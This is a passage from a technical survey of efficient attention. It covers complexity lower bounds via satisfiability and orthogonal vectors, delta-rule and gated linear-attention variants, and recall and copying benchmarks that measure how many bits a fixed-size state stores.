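In practice, search can replace much of the summing over keys. Zharkov, Padaki and colleagues (2026), in *Attention via Black-Box Vector Search*, give each key i a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and retrieve the keys with the highest values of exp(q·kᵢ)/uᵢ. Appending −ln uᵢ to each key and 1 to the query makes this an ordinary search for the largest inner products. After a suitable reweighting, about 1/ε² retrieved keys are enough for an error of ε relative to the length of the longest value vector, however long the text is.

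In a one-billion-parameter Llama model reading texts of 128,000 tokens, this gave better results than keeping only the keys with the highest scores. The theorem counts only the retrieved keys, not the work of finding them. In the worst case, the search again takes quadratic time. The model also still has to store the keys and values of every token.

### The conjecture behind the lower bounds

The lower bounds for attention start from the satisfiability problem. Given a list of clauses, each containing at most k variables or their negations, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one item in every clause true. Trying every assignment of N variables takes about 2^N steps. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm does substantially better for large k, meaning that for every constant c < 1 there is some k for which the problem can't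 be solved in 2^(cN) steps. Under the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent must be at least some positive constant times N, even for k = 3.

The link to attention is the orthogonal vectors problem, the problem of deciding whether any two of n vectors of zeros and ones have an inner product of zero. To turn a formula into vectors, we split its variables into two halves and make one vector for each assignment of each half. The vector has one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.

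*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives an example with the clauses (x₁ or y₁), (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁). Setting x₁ false and x₂ true gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). Their inner product is zero, so the two assignments together satisfy the formula. If y₁ and y₂ are both false instead, the second vector is (1, 1, 0) and the inner product is 1, because the first clause fails.

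Each list has n = 2^(N/2) vectors, so comparing all pairs takes about n² = 2^N steps. An algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in n^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps for every k, which the strong hypothesis rules out.

Alman and Yu (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, show how one softmax head can detect an orthogonal pair among n binary vectors of length d. The head uses the vectors as both queries and keys and multiplies their inner products by −3 ln n, so a pair with inner product p has similarity n^(−3p). This is 1 for an orthogonal pair and at most 1/n³ for any other. An extra vector of zeros, which always has similarity 1, takes nearly all the weight when a vector has no orthogonal partner, like a sink token. Each value is the number of ones in the vector. If an orthogonal pair exists, some output is at least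 1/(n + 1), and if none exists, every output is at most d/n². For 1,000 vectors of length 20, these bounds are about 0.001 and 0.00002. A fast algorithm for this head would therefore also detect orthogonal pairs quickly.

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted both hypotheses. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms solve k-satisfiability for any fixed k in 2^(O(N log log N / √(log N))) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant times N, which contradicts even the weaker hypothesis.

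The lower bounds for attention still hold because they assume only that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors gives a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but the reverse does not follow. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that nobody has turned the new satisfiability algorithms into a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors. For vectors of length c·log n, the exponent of the best known running time is still only slightly below 2, and it approaches 2 as c grows.

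Alman and Song derive their bound from the hardness of approximate nearest-neighbour search, which follows from the hardness of orthogonal vectors. Huang and Chen state the bound for sharp attention directly under the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Their bound holds for any head dimension that grows with n, however slowly.

The conjecture has nevertheless lost much of its support. Brunner and colleagues recommend an older assumption, that satisfiability needs more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for inputs of length L and any positive ε. This still implies many other lower bounds, but not a quadratic one, which depends on the constant that multiplies N in the exponent. They point out that one suitable hypothesis, the version of the strong hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length, remains open. Through the splitting above, it would make orthogonal vectors hard when the number of entries is a power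 of log n, but not when it is proportional to log n, as it is in Alman and Song's theorem. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* derives a quadratic bound for vectors of about (log n)² entries from another new assumption about satisfiability, which researchers have had little time to try to refute.

In November, Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another hypothesis that researchers had used to argue that finding orthogonal vectors of moderate length is hard. It concerned finding fully connected groups in networks whose links join three or more points. Fischer notes that each of the central hypotheses refuted that autumn was refuted by an algebraic algorithm.

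Chukhin shows, without relying on a conjecture, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly n² gates to find orthogonal vectors whose length is a large enough power of log n. This gives little evidence about algebraic methods, because such circuits need enormous size even to tell whether a long list of bits has an even number of ones. The quadratic bound for sharp attention is still the best guess, but the main evidence for it is now that nobody has found a faster algorithm so far.

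### Comparing documents

Alman and Yu study the problem of finding the most similar or least similar pair among n documents. They represent each document by a vector that records which of ℓ keywords it contains, and measure similarity by the cosine between vectors. They prove that finding either pair takes nearly quadratic time in the worst case. They also show that one softmax head, with a small network before and after it, can decide whether any pair's similarity is above or below a given threshold. Any model that runs in substantially less than quadratic time, including linear attention, must therefore fail on some inputs that this small transformer handles.

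The result for the least similar pair still holds unchanged after the events of 2026. Two documents have similarity zero exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, so an algorithm that finds the least similar pair also finds an orthogonal pair if there is one. An approximation within a multiplicative factor is enough, because any multiple of zero is zero. The bound holds when the number of keywords is proportional to log n.

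The theorem about the most similar pair needs a much longer proof and far more keywords. Alman and Yu state its approximate version under the strong hypothesis alone, but they say that either conjecture yields their hardness results. Their proof follows a method that Karthik and Manurangsi used to show that approximate search for the largest inner product is at least as hard as finding orthogonal vectors. This result therefore also appears to hold under either conjecture.

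For linear attention with a causal mask, a counting argument gives a lower bound on the size of the state without relying on any conjecture. With 20 keywords, there are 92,378 possible documents that contain the first keyword and exactly nine others. Any two of them share the first keyword, so no pair has similarity zero. Suppose a model has read some of these documents, and the next one contains ten keywords but not the first. Only one of the 92,378 has similarity zero with it, the one that contains the other ten keywords. To determine whether the model has already read that document, for every possible next document, the state must record which of the 92,378 have appeared, and that takes 92,378 bits.

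In a 64-feature head, S and Z hold 4,160 numbers, which take up 66,560 bits at two bytes each. A whole model has many such heads, so it would fail only on much longer lists. But two more keywords nearly quadruple the bits the task requires, while the state stays the same size.

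## Later versions of the state: correcting, forgetting and dropping the normaliser

The state cannot grow, so a model has to use it well. The linear attention of 2020 only adds to the state S and never removes what it has stored. Newer versions correct old entries, let the state fade and drop the normaliser. These changes improve what the state holds but do not make a query more selective in reading it. Switching Linear Attention, from September 2026, is a partial exception.

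### The state as fast weights

The weights of an ordinary neural network stay fixed once training ends. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a pair of networks in which a slow one learns to change the weights of a fast one as input arrives. In one version, the slow network produces two vectors at each step and adds their outer product, a table of each entry of one multiplied by each entry of the other, to the fast weights.

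Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention does the same, apart from the normaliser. The learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the slow weights. S is the weight matrix of a one-layer network that turns a query into an output, and each token updates S by adding φ(k)vᵀ.

Plain addition lets overlapping keys interfere, and it also gives the model no way to edit an entry. Suppose a text says that Mary lives in Paris and later that she has moved to Oslo. Softmax attention keeps both key-value pairs in its cache, so a later query may still separate them. Linear attention adds both pairs into a single state, and if their keys are identical, no query can separate the two values.

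Schlag and colleagues tested this with sequences of 40 key-value pairs that used 20 keys, so many keys received several values. The model had to return the latest value for a key. A model that updated its state by plain addition failed, while one that corrected old entries learned the task.

### The delta rule

The correcting rule starts with a read. Before the model writes the value vᵢ under the key kᵢ, it looks up what the state currently returns for that key:

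v̄ = Sᵢ₋₁ᵀφ(kᵢ)

It then mixes the old and the new value, using a number β between 0 and 1 that a learned gate computes from the current token:

v_new = β·vᵢ + (1 − β)·v̄

Finally it subtracts v̄ from the entry and adds v_new. The net change is v_new − v̄ = β(vᵢ − v̄), so the update is

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + β·φ(kᵢ)(vᵢ − v̄)ᵀ

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for training simple networks. It is also one step of gradient descent on half the squared distance between v̄ and vᵢ, with β as the learning rate. A model that uses it in effect trains a small linear network on the text's key-value pairs as it processes the text.

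Suppose the text in the Mary example also says that John lives in Rome, and that the keys for Mary and John are perpendicular and of length 1. The table shows what each key returns after the text has mentioned Paris, Rome and Oslo, in that order. Peng and colleagues proposed the decay rule for linear attention at about the same time as Schlag and colleagues introduced the delta rule. The decay rule multiplies the whole state by 1 − β, then adds β times the new pair. In the table, it applies only to the last write.

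| Rule for the last write | Mary's key returns | John's key returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Paris + Oslo | Rome |
| Plain addition, then the normaliser | ½ Paris + ½ Oslo | Rome |
| Decay rule, β = 1 | Oslo | nothing |
| Delta rule, β = ½ | ½ Paris + ½ Oslo | Rome |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | Oslo | Rome |

The decay rule can replace Mary's city only by erasing John's as well. The delta rule replaces the one and leaves the other alone.

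Real keys overlap, which makes the result less tidy. If Mary's key is (1, 0), John's is (0.6, 0.8) and β is 1 for every write, the two rules give these results:

| Rule | Mary's key returns | John's key returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1 Paris + 0.6 Rome + 1 Oslo | 0.6 Paris + 1 Rome + 0.6 Oslo |
| Delta rule | 1 Oslo | 0.64 Rome + 0.6 Oslo − 0.38 Paris |

Looking up the most recently written key returns its new value exactly. But part of each correction also applies to overlapping keys, so after the update for Mary's move, looking up John's key returns a result that includes 0.6 of Oslo.

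Mary's query now puts all its weight on one value because the delta rule has removed the stale value from the memory. Reading from the memory is no more selective than before. The output is still φ(q)ᵀS, a linear function of the query's features, so a query whose features lie halfway between those of two keys returns the average of what the two keys return.

### The test on WikiText-103

Schlag and colleagues also trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of 28,000 long Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. The medium-sized models had about 90 million parameters and eight heads per layer, with 32 features per head. They read 384 words at a time, 12 times the number of features in a head, so the memory was well over its capacity. The table gives the perplexity, where lower is better.

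| Medium model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Linear attention, plain addition | 31.1 | 33.0 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| Performer, plain addition | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Performer, delta rule | 30.0 | 31.8 |

On the validation articles, the delta rule closed 1.4 points of the 3.2-point gap between plain linear attention and softmax. In a smaller model with 40 million parameters, it closed 3.0 of 4.1 points. It also helped the Performer, which uses random features, so the gain does not depend on elu(x) + 1. Training slowed only slightly, from 66,000 to 63,000 words per second.

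The best delta model, which had no position encoding, scored 28.1 on the validation articles, almost the same as softmax. On the test articles it scored 31.1 against 29.6 for softmax, so correcting the memory did not close the gap.

### What became of the normaliser

Almost all later versions of linear attention also leave out the normaliser, Z. With a positive feature map, every token adds to Z and nothing is subtracted, so it grows without end. Under plain addition, S can grow along with Z, which can keep their ratio sensible. The delta rule changes S only when there is something to correct, so S no longer grows along with Z.

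A head with a single feature that always equals 1 shows the problem. Suppose every token stores the value 1, with β = 1. Without a normaliser, the first token writes 1 into the state, every later correction is zero, and the head correctly keeps returning 1. With a normaliser, S and Z both equal 1 after the first token. The second token's correction is zero, so S stays at 1 while Z rises to 2, and the output falls to 0.5. It stays there because each later token adds 0.5 to S and 1 to Z.

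In the ablation by Schlag and colleagues, removing the normaliser lowered the medium delta model's validation perplexity from 30.4 to 29.7. For models without position encoding, it lowered perplexity from 29.2 to 28.1. On the test articles, the reductions were smaller, at 0.6 and 0.1 points respectively, so the normaliser did little harm for short segments.

The normaliser mattered much more when the models carried their state from one segment to the next instead of starting afresh every 384 words. The delta model worked only without it, reaching a perplexity of 27.8. Plain linear attention failed either way, with a perplexity above 260 with the normaliser and above 1,600 without it. Removing the normaliser is therefore safe only if something else keeps the state from growing.

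The same experiment included Transformer-XL, a softmax model that keeps a limited stretch of past tokens. With a memory of about 130,000 numbers, as small as the delta model's, it scored 65.7. With 8 times as much memory it scored 29.3, still behind the delta model, and with 16 times as much it scored 26.4.

Training still needed another kind of normalisation. Schlag and colleagues divided each feature vector by the sum of its entries, and their delta models diverged without this step. This can happen because a write multiplies the error at its own key by 1 − β‖φ(k)‖². If φ(k) is (3, 1), its squared length is 10, and a write with β = 1 turns an error of 1 into an error of −9. After division by the sum, the vector is (0.75, 0.25), with squared length 0.625, and the same write reduces the error to 0.375.

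But dividing by the sum can make writes too weak. A vector spread evenly over 32 features has a squared length of 1/32, so even a write with β = 1 removes only about 3 percent of the error.

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) therefore divides each feature vector by its length, which worked better. With β = 1, a write now replaces everything stored in the direction of the key and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. The paper also replaces elu(x) + 1 with SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), because it too performed better.

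A faster training algorithm made DeltaNet, the model in that paper, practical to use. Each correction depends on the state after the previous token, so a straightforward program has to process the tokens one at a time. The faster algorithm works in chunks, like the faster programs for plain linear attention. Within a chunk, a token's correction depends on the earlier corrections only through the inner products of the keys. A GPU can compute all these products at once, solve for all the corrections together, and update S once per chunk.

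With these changes, the output is no longer a weighted average. The weights don't add up to one, so the size of the output depends on how much the state has stored in the direction of the query. Models therefore rescale the output before passing it on. Weights can also be negative. SiLU dips to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs, so a plain inner product of SiLU features can be negative. The delta rule can produce negative weights even with positive features, like the −0.38 on Paris in the example.

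The earlier limit of C/N on the average weight does not apply to such weights, because it assumes non-negative features and a normaliser. The rank limit still applies, because the output remains a linear function of C features.

Dropping the normaliser keeps the memory stable over long inputs, but it doesn't restore the query's control over sharpness. A longer query vector would give a larger output but not a more selective one, and dividing φ(q) by its length removes even that effect.

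### Forget, erase and write gates

The delta rule edits one entry at a time, but when a text changes subject, a model may need to clear the entries from thousands of earlier tokens at once. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) therefore adds a forget gate, a learned number α between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole state at each token. Mamba-2, from the closely related family of state-space models, already had such a gate but no correction step.

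All these versions fit one formula. Let k stand for the key's feature vector after normalisation. The model shrinks the old state and then makes one edit:

S̄ = D·Sᵢ₋₁

Sᵢ = S̄ + k(z − S̄ᵀe)ᵀ

The diagonal matrix D determines how much of each row of the state survives. The erase vector e determines what the model reads out and subtracts, and z is the value it writes.

| Version | D (forget) | e (erase) | z (write) |
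|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1 | 0 | v |
| Mamba-2 | one α for the whole state | 0 | v |
| DeltaNet | 1 | β·k | β·v |
| Gated DeltaNet | one α for the whole state | β·k | β·v |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one α per feature | β·k | β·v |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | one α per feature | b⊙k, one b per feature | w⊙v, one w per value entry |

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the three newest versions, the correction step compares the new value with the faded state. *SWGDN* (2026) points out that forgetting therefore also changes what this step has to correct.

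Forgetting compounds with each token. If the gate α stays at 0.999, an entry keeps 37 percent of its strength after 1,000 tokens and 2 percent after 4,000. Gated DeltaNet behaves like DeltaNet when α is near 1, and it erases the state when α is near 0. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could recall one fact hidden in a long text. With repetitive filler, DeltaNet recalled the fact almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 gradually lost it. With real essays as filler, DeltaNet's memory became cluttered, and the models with a forget gate did better.

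Forgetting shifts weight towards recent tokens whatever the query is. This helps a head retrieve the latest mention of a name, but not the first.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Kimi Delta Attention as Gated DeltaNet with finer-grained gating. Each feature has its own rate of forgetting, so some can hold facts from the start of a text while others follow the current sentence. With a single α, preserving an old fact also preserves the irrelevant information stored with it. Separate rates can keep a memory of the same size cleaner, but a query still reads it linearly.

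In all these versions, β sets both how much old content a write removes and how much new content it adds. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) separates these roles, using an erase gate b for each feature and a write gate w for each entry of the value. With b = 0 and w = 1, the update is plain addition to the faded state. With b = 1 and w = 0, the model erases an entry and puts nothing in its place. If both gates equal the same number β, the update is that of Kimi Delta Attention.

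A model with a single β could already write less by producing a smaller value v, so erasing and writing were less tightly linked than it seems. But it had no similar way to erase through some features and spare others, which may be why the erase gate turned out to matter more.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested this in models of 1.3 billion parameters by averaging one gate over its entries, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. WikiText perplexity was 15.90 with both gates intact, 16.12 with only the erase gate intact and 16.55 with only the write gate intact. These figures can't be compared with those of 2021, because these models were trained on web text and used word pieces instead of whole words as tokens.

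Another version kept the gates but dropped the correction, so it only added to the faded state. Its perplexity was 16.28, modestly worse than with the correction, but it scored 7 to 18 points lower on three tests of finding hidden facts. So the correction helps most when old entries compete with the one the model needs.

Adding gates does not always lower the loss. In the matched runs of Cerruti and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet-2 did worse than the simpler Kimi Delta Attention, though each figure came from a single run. Researchers are still adding gates. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives each feature its own readout weight and its own rate of integration, so features can work on different timescales. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) adds a second erase direction, because in the versions above the erase vector always comes from the current key.

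The forget, erase and write gates depend only on the current token, not on any comparison between a query and the stored keys. They control what the memory holds, but they don't let a query pick one entry out of many more precisely than the features allow.

### Several memories and a choice among them

*Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as regression, in which the layer fits a function from keys to values as it reads the text. Linear attention fits one linear function, while softmax attention fits a nonlinear one. The paper's layer, SwiLA, fits several linear functions in each head and chooses among them.

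The choice is separate for each entry of the value. For one such entry, map j holds a vector of weights wⱼ and predicts wⱼ·k for the key k. If the actual value is v, its error is δⱼ = v − wⱼ·k. Each map's share of responsibility for the new pair is

rⱼ = πⱼ·exp(−δⱼ²/2) / [π₁·exp(−δ₁²/2) + … + π_J·exp(−δ_J²/2)]

where J is the number of maps and πⱼ is a prior probability that the layer computes from the current token. Each map then applies the delta rule in proportion to its responsibility:

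wⱼ ← wⱼ + β·rⱼ·δⱼ·k

To read, the layer computes a second set of probabilities π′ⱼ from the token that asks, and returns

π′₁·(w₁·q) + … + π′_J·(w_J·q)

Suppose a head has two maps with equal priors, the key has length 1 and β is 1. For this key, the first map predicts 4 and the second predicts 0, while the value is 3. The errors are −1 and 3, so the responsibilities are 0.98 and 0.02. The update moves the first map's prediction from 4 to 3.02 and the second's from 0 to 0.05. The pair is stored almost entirely in the first map, which already fitted it better, and the second map barely changes. With a single map, the delta rule would apply every correction to that map.

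The update thus uses an exponential again, but applies it to prediction errors instead of scores. This makes writing selective and keeps the memory cleaner. The probabilities π′ also make reading sharper, because a token can put nearly all its weight on one map, so the others contribute little.

The layer can choose among only a few maps, four per head in the language models, and reading within a map is still linear. When reading, it cannot use prediction errors to choose a map, because the value being looked up is unknown. The choice therefore depends on how well the token itself indicates the right map.

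A variant called Temporal SwiLA lets the choice of map persist from token to token. This helps in cases like Lee and colleagues' example of an essay that compares Harry Styles with Harry Potter, where the right value for "Harry" depends on which of the two the paragraph is about.

To test how well SwiLA can imitate softmax attention, Lee and colleagues generated sequences of 512 random tokens from 32 clusters and passed them through one softmax head with fixed random matrices. They then trained SwiLA and DeltaNet to reproduce the head's outputs. Both had the same state size in each comparison, ranging from one to 32 blocks of 32 × 32 numbers. DeltaNet used the blocks as separate heads, while SwiLA could divide them between heads and maps.

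SwiLA came closer to the softmax head at every size. With two blocks, one head with two maps clearly beat two DeltaNet heads. As the budget grew, the best configurations tended to balance heads and maps. However, with 32 clusters, each contains about 16 of the 512 tokens, so the test mostly measures how well a layer tells groups apart and gives little evidence of how well it finds a single token among hundreds.

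Lee and colleagues also trained language models with 374 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. The models that use only linear attention all had the same state size. Perplexity on WikiText was 29.8 for DeltaNet, 28.8 for SwiLA and 28.2 for softmax attention. With a separate forget gate for each feature, as in Kimi Delta Attention, SwiLA reached 27.8, about the same as Gated DeltaNet at 27.7. Kimi Delta Attention itself, which has one larger map per head instead of four smaller ones, reached 23.4. On six tasks that require finding information in a text, the best SwiLA variant averaged 20.6 percent, slightly ahead of Kimi Delta Attention at 20.3 but far behind softmax attention at 28.3.

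Switching also makes the model slower. At 1.3 billion parameters, SwiLA trained about half as fast as Gated DeltaNet and took 1.25 to 1.5 times as long to generate text, though it was still four to five times faster than softmax attention at generation. Training is slow because the responsibilities depend on the state, which makes the update nonlinear, so the chunk algorithm for the delta rule no longer applies directly. Lee and colleagues got around this by guessing all the states, then refining the guesses with repeated passes of the chunk algorithm. About ten passes were enough, but this was no faster than processing the tokens one at a time.

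In an ablation on models with 115 million parameters, plain SwiLA left about 40 percent of its maps almost unused and had a perplexity of 36.8. Adding a training loss that rewards balanced use lowered the perplexity to 16.8. Temporal SwiLA reached 16.7 with or without that loss.

When the total state size is fixed, adding maps shortens the keys and values in each one. Raising the number of maps from 4 to 16 therefore made Temporal SwiLA slightly worse, at 16.9.

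## Controlled tests of recall and copying

Researchers measure how much a fixed-size state can hold by training small models on sequences of random symbols. The models can't use associations learned in training to work out which items belong together, as they often can when completing a name in ordinary text. The experimenter also sets the number of items to remember, which can't be determined exactly for ordinary text.

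### Recalling pairs

The most common test is multi-query associative recall, or MQAR, which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced. A sequence starts with a list of key-value pairs, for example

K 4 M 9 R 2

followed by filler in which some of the keys reappear, say M, then K, then R. The model has to answer 9, 4 and 2 at those points, and only these answers count. Each new sequence pairs the keys with new random values.

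Older tests had one question per sequence and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Models built from gated convolutions, which mix positions with filters fixed after training, solved those tests perfectly but did worse than softmax attention at recall in real text. Arora and colleagues concluded that the tests were too easy. When a model's vectors have more entries than the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have a direction perpendicular to all the others, so keys need not interfere. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half keys and half values, prevents this. A complete lookup table would need 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 17 million, while the states in these tests have between 256 and 131,072 entries.

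A model that guesses among 4,096 values is right, on average, once in 4,096 tries. One that remembers which values appeared in a sequence of n pairs, but not their keys, is right once in n tries. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) also shuffle which key goes with which value in a test sequence and count how often the model still gives the old answer. A model that looks up the key should almost never give the old answer.

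Linear attention computes each write from one token, but a key and its value are neighbouring tokens, so a single layer needs an extra part to combine them before it can solve the task. Most recent versions use a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the three before it. In Boesch and Wee's small Gated DeltaNet, adding the convolution raised accuracy on 32 pairs from 52 to 98 percent. With a better learning rate, the model reached 87 percent without it, so the convolution helps partly by making the task easier to learn. Softmax attention has the same difficulty. In a harder variant of MQAR by Lee and colleagues, the transformer needed two layers, while most of the recurrent models nearly solved the task with one once their state was large enough.

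### The capacity test of 2021

Schlag and colleagues ran an early version of such a test. They used keys with 64 entries, gave the model between 20 and 600 pairs, and asked for one value at the end. Linear attention with elu(x) + 1, which has 64 features at this key length, began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Their own feature map, with 128, 256 or 384 features, began to fail as the number of pairs approached the number of features. The Performer never reached zero error with up to 512 random features. Softmax attention worked well up to about 500 pairs, then had trouble converging fully.

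The result matches the rule that a head can keep at most as many keys completely separate as it has features. But the test required the model to output an exact vector, with a 1 for the right value and 0 for all the others, so any leakage from another key counted as an error. A model predicting a token only has to rank the right one first, and by that measure a layer can hold many more key-value pairs.

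### One pair per 32 entries

Lindqvist and Orvieto used MQAR to measure this in November 2026. Their basic model has one attention layer of width 64 with four heads and a state of 1,024 entries. They compared softmax attention with several kinds of linear attention, including DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Their plain linear attention only adds to its state and has no normaliser. It uses SiLU features scaled to length 1, so the results do not directly cover elu(x) + 1.

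Softmax attention solved every setting. The linear versions levelled off at about 32 correct pairs, however many pairs the sequence contained. Of these, plain linear attention and DeltaNet did best, while the versions with forget gates learned more slowly and gradually caught up. With states of 256 and 4,096 entries, the linear versions again got about one pair correct for every 32 entries. Accuracy fell smoothly as the sequences grew, as one would expect if the pairs increasingly interfere with each other.

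The layout of the state had little effect on recall in plain linear attention. Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the width from 32 to 512, the parameter count from 0.27 to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16, and made keys up to four times longer or shorter than values. Most models with the same number of state entries recalled about the same number of pairs. The largest exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with few heads whose keys and values differed in length.

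### Where the number comes from

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. They simplify Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, to linear attention with a short convolution in front. They trained this model on MQAR and translated its state back into a table with a row and a column for each token. The entries for pairs in the sequence stood out clearly, and there was little elsewhere, so the state works as a compressed lookup table.

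The compression creates noise, and its size is easy to estimate. Suppose keys and values are random vectors of length 1, with N entries for keys and D for values, so the state has S = N·D entries. When the layer looks up a key, the right value gets a score of about 1. Each of the other stored pairs adds the product of two accidental overlaps, which are typically about 1/√N between the keys and 1/√D between the values. The variance of this product is 1/S, and n pairs together give a variance of n/S. The right value must beat the highest of V noisy scores, where V is the vocabulary size, and that maximum is about √(2 ln V) times the typical noise. The chance of a correct answer is therefore approximately

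Φ(√(S/n) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. Half of the answers are right when S = 2n·ln V.

This formula implies that a larger vocabulary should reduce capacity slightly. At the halfway point, a pair should take 18.0 entries with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 20.8 with 32,768, an increase of 15 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured 32 and 36 entries per pair, an increase of about 13 percent.

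They also tested the rule at the scale of a language model. One layer of their 340-million-parameter models has eight heads with states of 128 × 128, or 131,072 entries. At 36 entries per pair, the layer should recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained a single such layer on sequences with increasing numbers of pairs, up to 4,096 in a text of about 16,000 tokens. At 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 (84 percent) and plain linear attention 3,018 (74 percent). Koren and colleagues' formula gives 86 percent, but it assumes random vectors and plain addition, so its closeness to the DeltaNet figure is partly luck.

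The layer has only 1,024 features across all its heads, so it recalled about three times as many pairs as it could keep perfectly separate.

However, recall depends on more than state size. *Kernelized Linear Attention* tested two gated versions of its layer on MQAR. With 1,024 pairs, the version with a state of about 270 kilobytes recalled 57 percent, while one with a state four times as large recalled 34 percent. The rule of 32 entries per pair applies to layers that use their state in similar ways, and a poorly chosen gate can waste most of the state.

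The variant by Lee and colleagues gives each key a different value in each of four contexts and marks the context with a single token at the start of each block. With 32 keys, a layer must store 128 associations and track which context applies. The smallest model to do this almost perfectly was Temporal SwiLA, which can keep separate maps for separate contexts. Its state had 4,096 entries, again 32 for each association.

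### Copying random tokens

In the copying task, the model reads a string of random tokens and a marker, and then has to reproduce the string. There are no separate keys, so the model has to find its place by other means. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small softmax transformer can copy the string with the induction pattern, matching the last few tokens it wrote instead of only the last one. This works unless the same run of tokens occurs twice. In a string of 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance that any run of two tokens repeats is below 1.7 percent.

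Lindqvist and Orvieto tested single layers with linear attention on this task. During copying, each layer received the correct previous token at every step, so a mistake did not affect later predictions. They also froze the state after the marker, so the layer could no longer write, erase or forget. In small models with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, all versions copied about one token for every 30 entries of state, and their totals differed by at most about 6 percent. However, they differed in which parts of the string they copied best. Versions with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention was slightly more accurate on the first 16.

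The versions' results diverged when the layer was scaled up to 131,072 entries and tested on copying 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Layer | Correct tokens | Accuracy | Features that fade within one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 3,743 | 91.4% | no gate |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 | 90.4% | no gate |
| Gated DeltaNet (one gate per head) | 3,605 | 88.0% | 0% |
| Gated linear attention, one gate per head | 3,428 | 83.7% | 0% |
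| Gated linear attention, one gate per feature | 2,738 | 66.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi Delta Attention (one gate per feature) | 1,988 | 48.5% | 43.7% |

The forget gates explain most of the differences. To copy a long string, a layer should forget nothing while reading it. Layers with a single gate per head learned this, and in Gated DeltaNet a stored item would take more than a billion tokens to lose half its strength. In layers with a gate for each feature, many gates ended up almost fully closed. In Kimi Delta Attention, 44 percent of the features lost at least half of their content at every token, and these features typically lost nearly all of it.

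Those features are useless for copying, so the layer can use only part of its state for the task. In Kimi Delta Attention, about 72 of the 128 features in each head (56 percent) retained their content, and the layer copied 54 percent as many tokens as DeltaNet. Gated linear attention with a gate per feature retained content in 70 percent of its features and copied 73 percent as many tokens as plain linear attention. The lost features therefore account for nearly all of the shortfall in copying.

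Opening the gates after training does not help. When Lindqvist and Orvieto set all the gates of Kimi Delta Attention to forget nothing, without retraining, its accuracy fell from 48.5 to 0.4 percent. The rest of the layer had adapted to the fading features, which presumably overwhelmed the others once they kept their content. The gate measurements come from a single training run for each version, so other runs might close more or fewer gates. Forgetting is also never useful in this task, though it can be in most text.

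Natural text was easier to copy than random tokens. Words in a text recur, and some are far more common than others, so each token carries less information. This may be why the same state held more tokens of text.

### Bits per entry

Counting in bits makes the tests comparable. A token drawn at random from 4,096 carries 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. A model that copies one such token for every 30 entries in its state therefore stores about 0.4 bits per entry.

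| Test | Bits per item | Entries per item | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR, 4,096 possible values | 12 | 32 | 0.38 |
| MQAR, 16,384 possible values | 14 | 36 | 0.39 |
| Copying, 4,096 possible tokens | 12 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Copying at large scale, plain linear attention | 15 | 35 | 0.43 |
| Copying at large scale, Kimi Delta Attention | 15 | 66 | 0.23 |

These figures count every correct answer at full value, so they slightly overstate the stored information. Except for the gated layer in the last row, they hardly vary with task, vocabulary or state size.

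An entry stored in two bytes has 16 bits, so the layers use about 2.5 percent of their memory's theoretical capacity. Most of the shortfall comes from the way linear attention reads its state. The formula of Koren and colleagues gives half of the answers right at S = 2n·ln V, where the n values contain n·log₂V bits. Dividing by S gives 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per entry, for any vocabulary. The threshold for the best possible matrix, d² = 2n·ln n, gives the same 0.72. A trained layer at 0.4 bits per entry reaches more than half of what a linear readout of random pairs allows. Storing several bits per entry would require a readout that can separate small differences in the numbers, which an inner product with a query cannot do.

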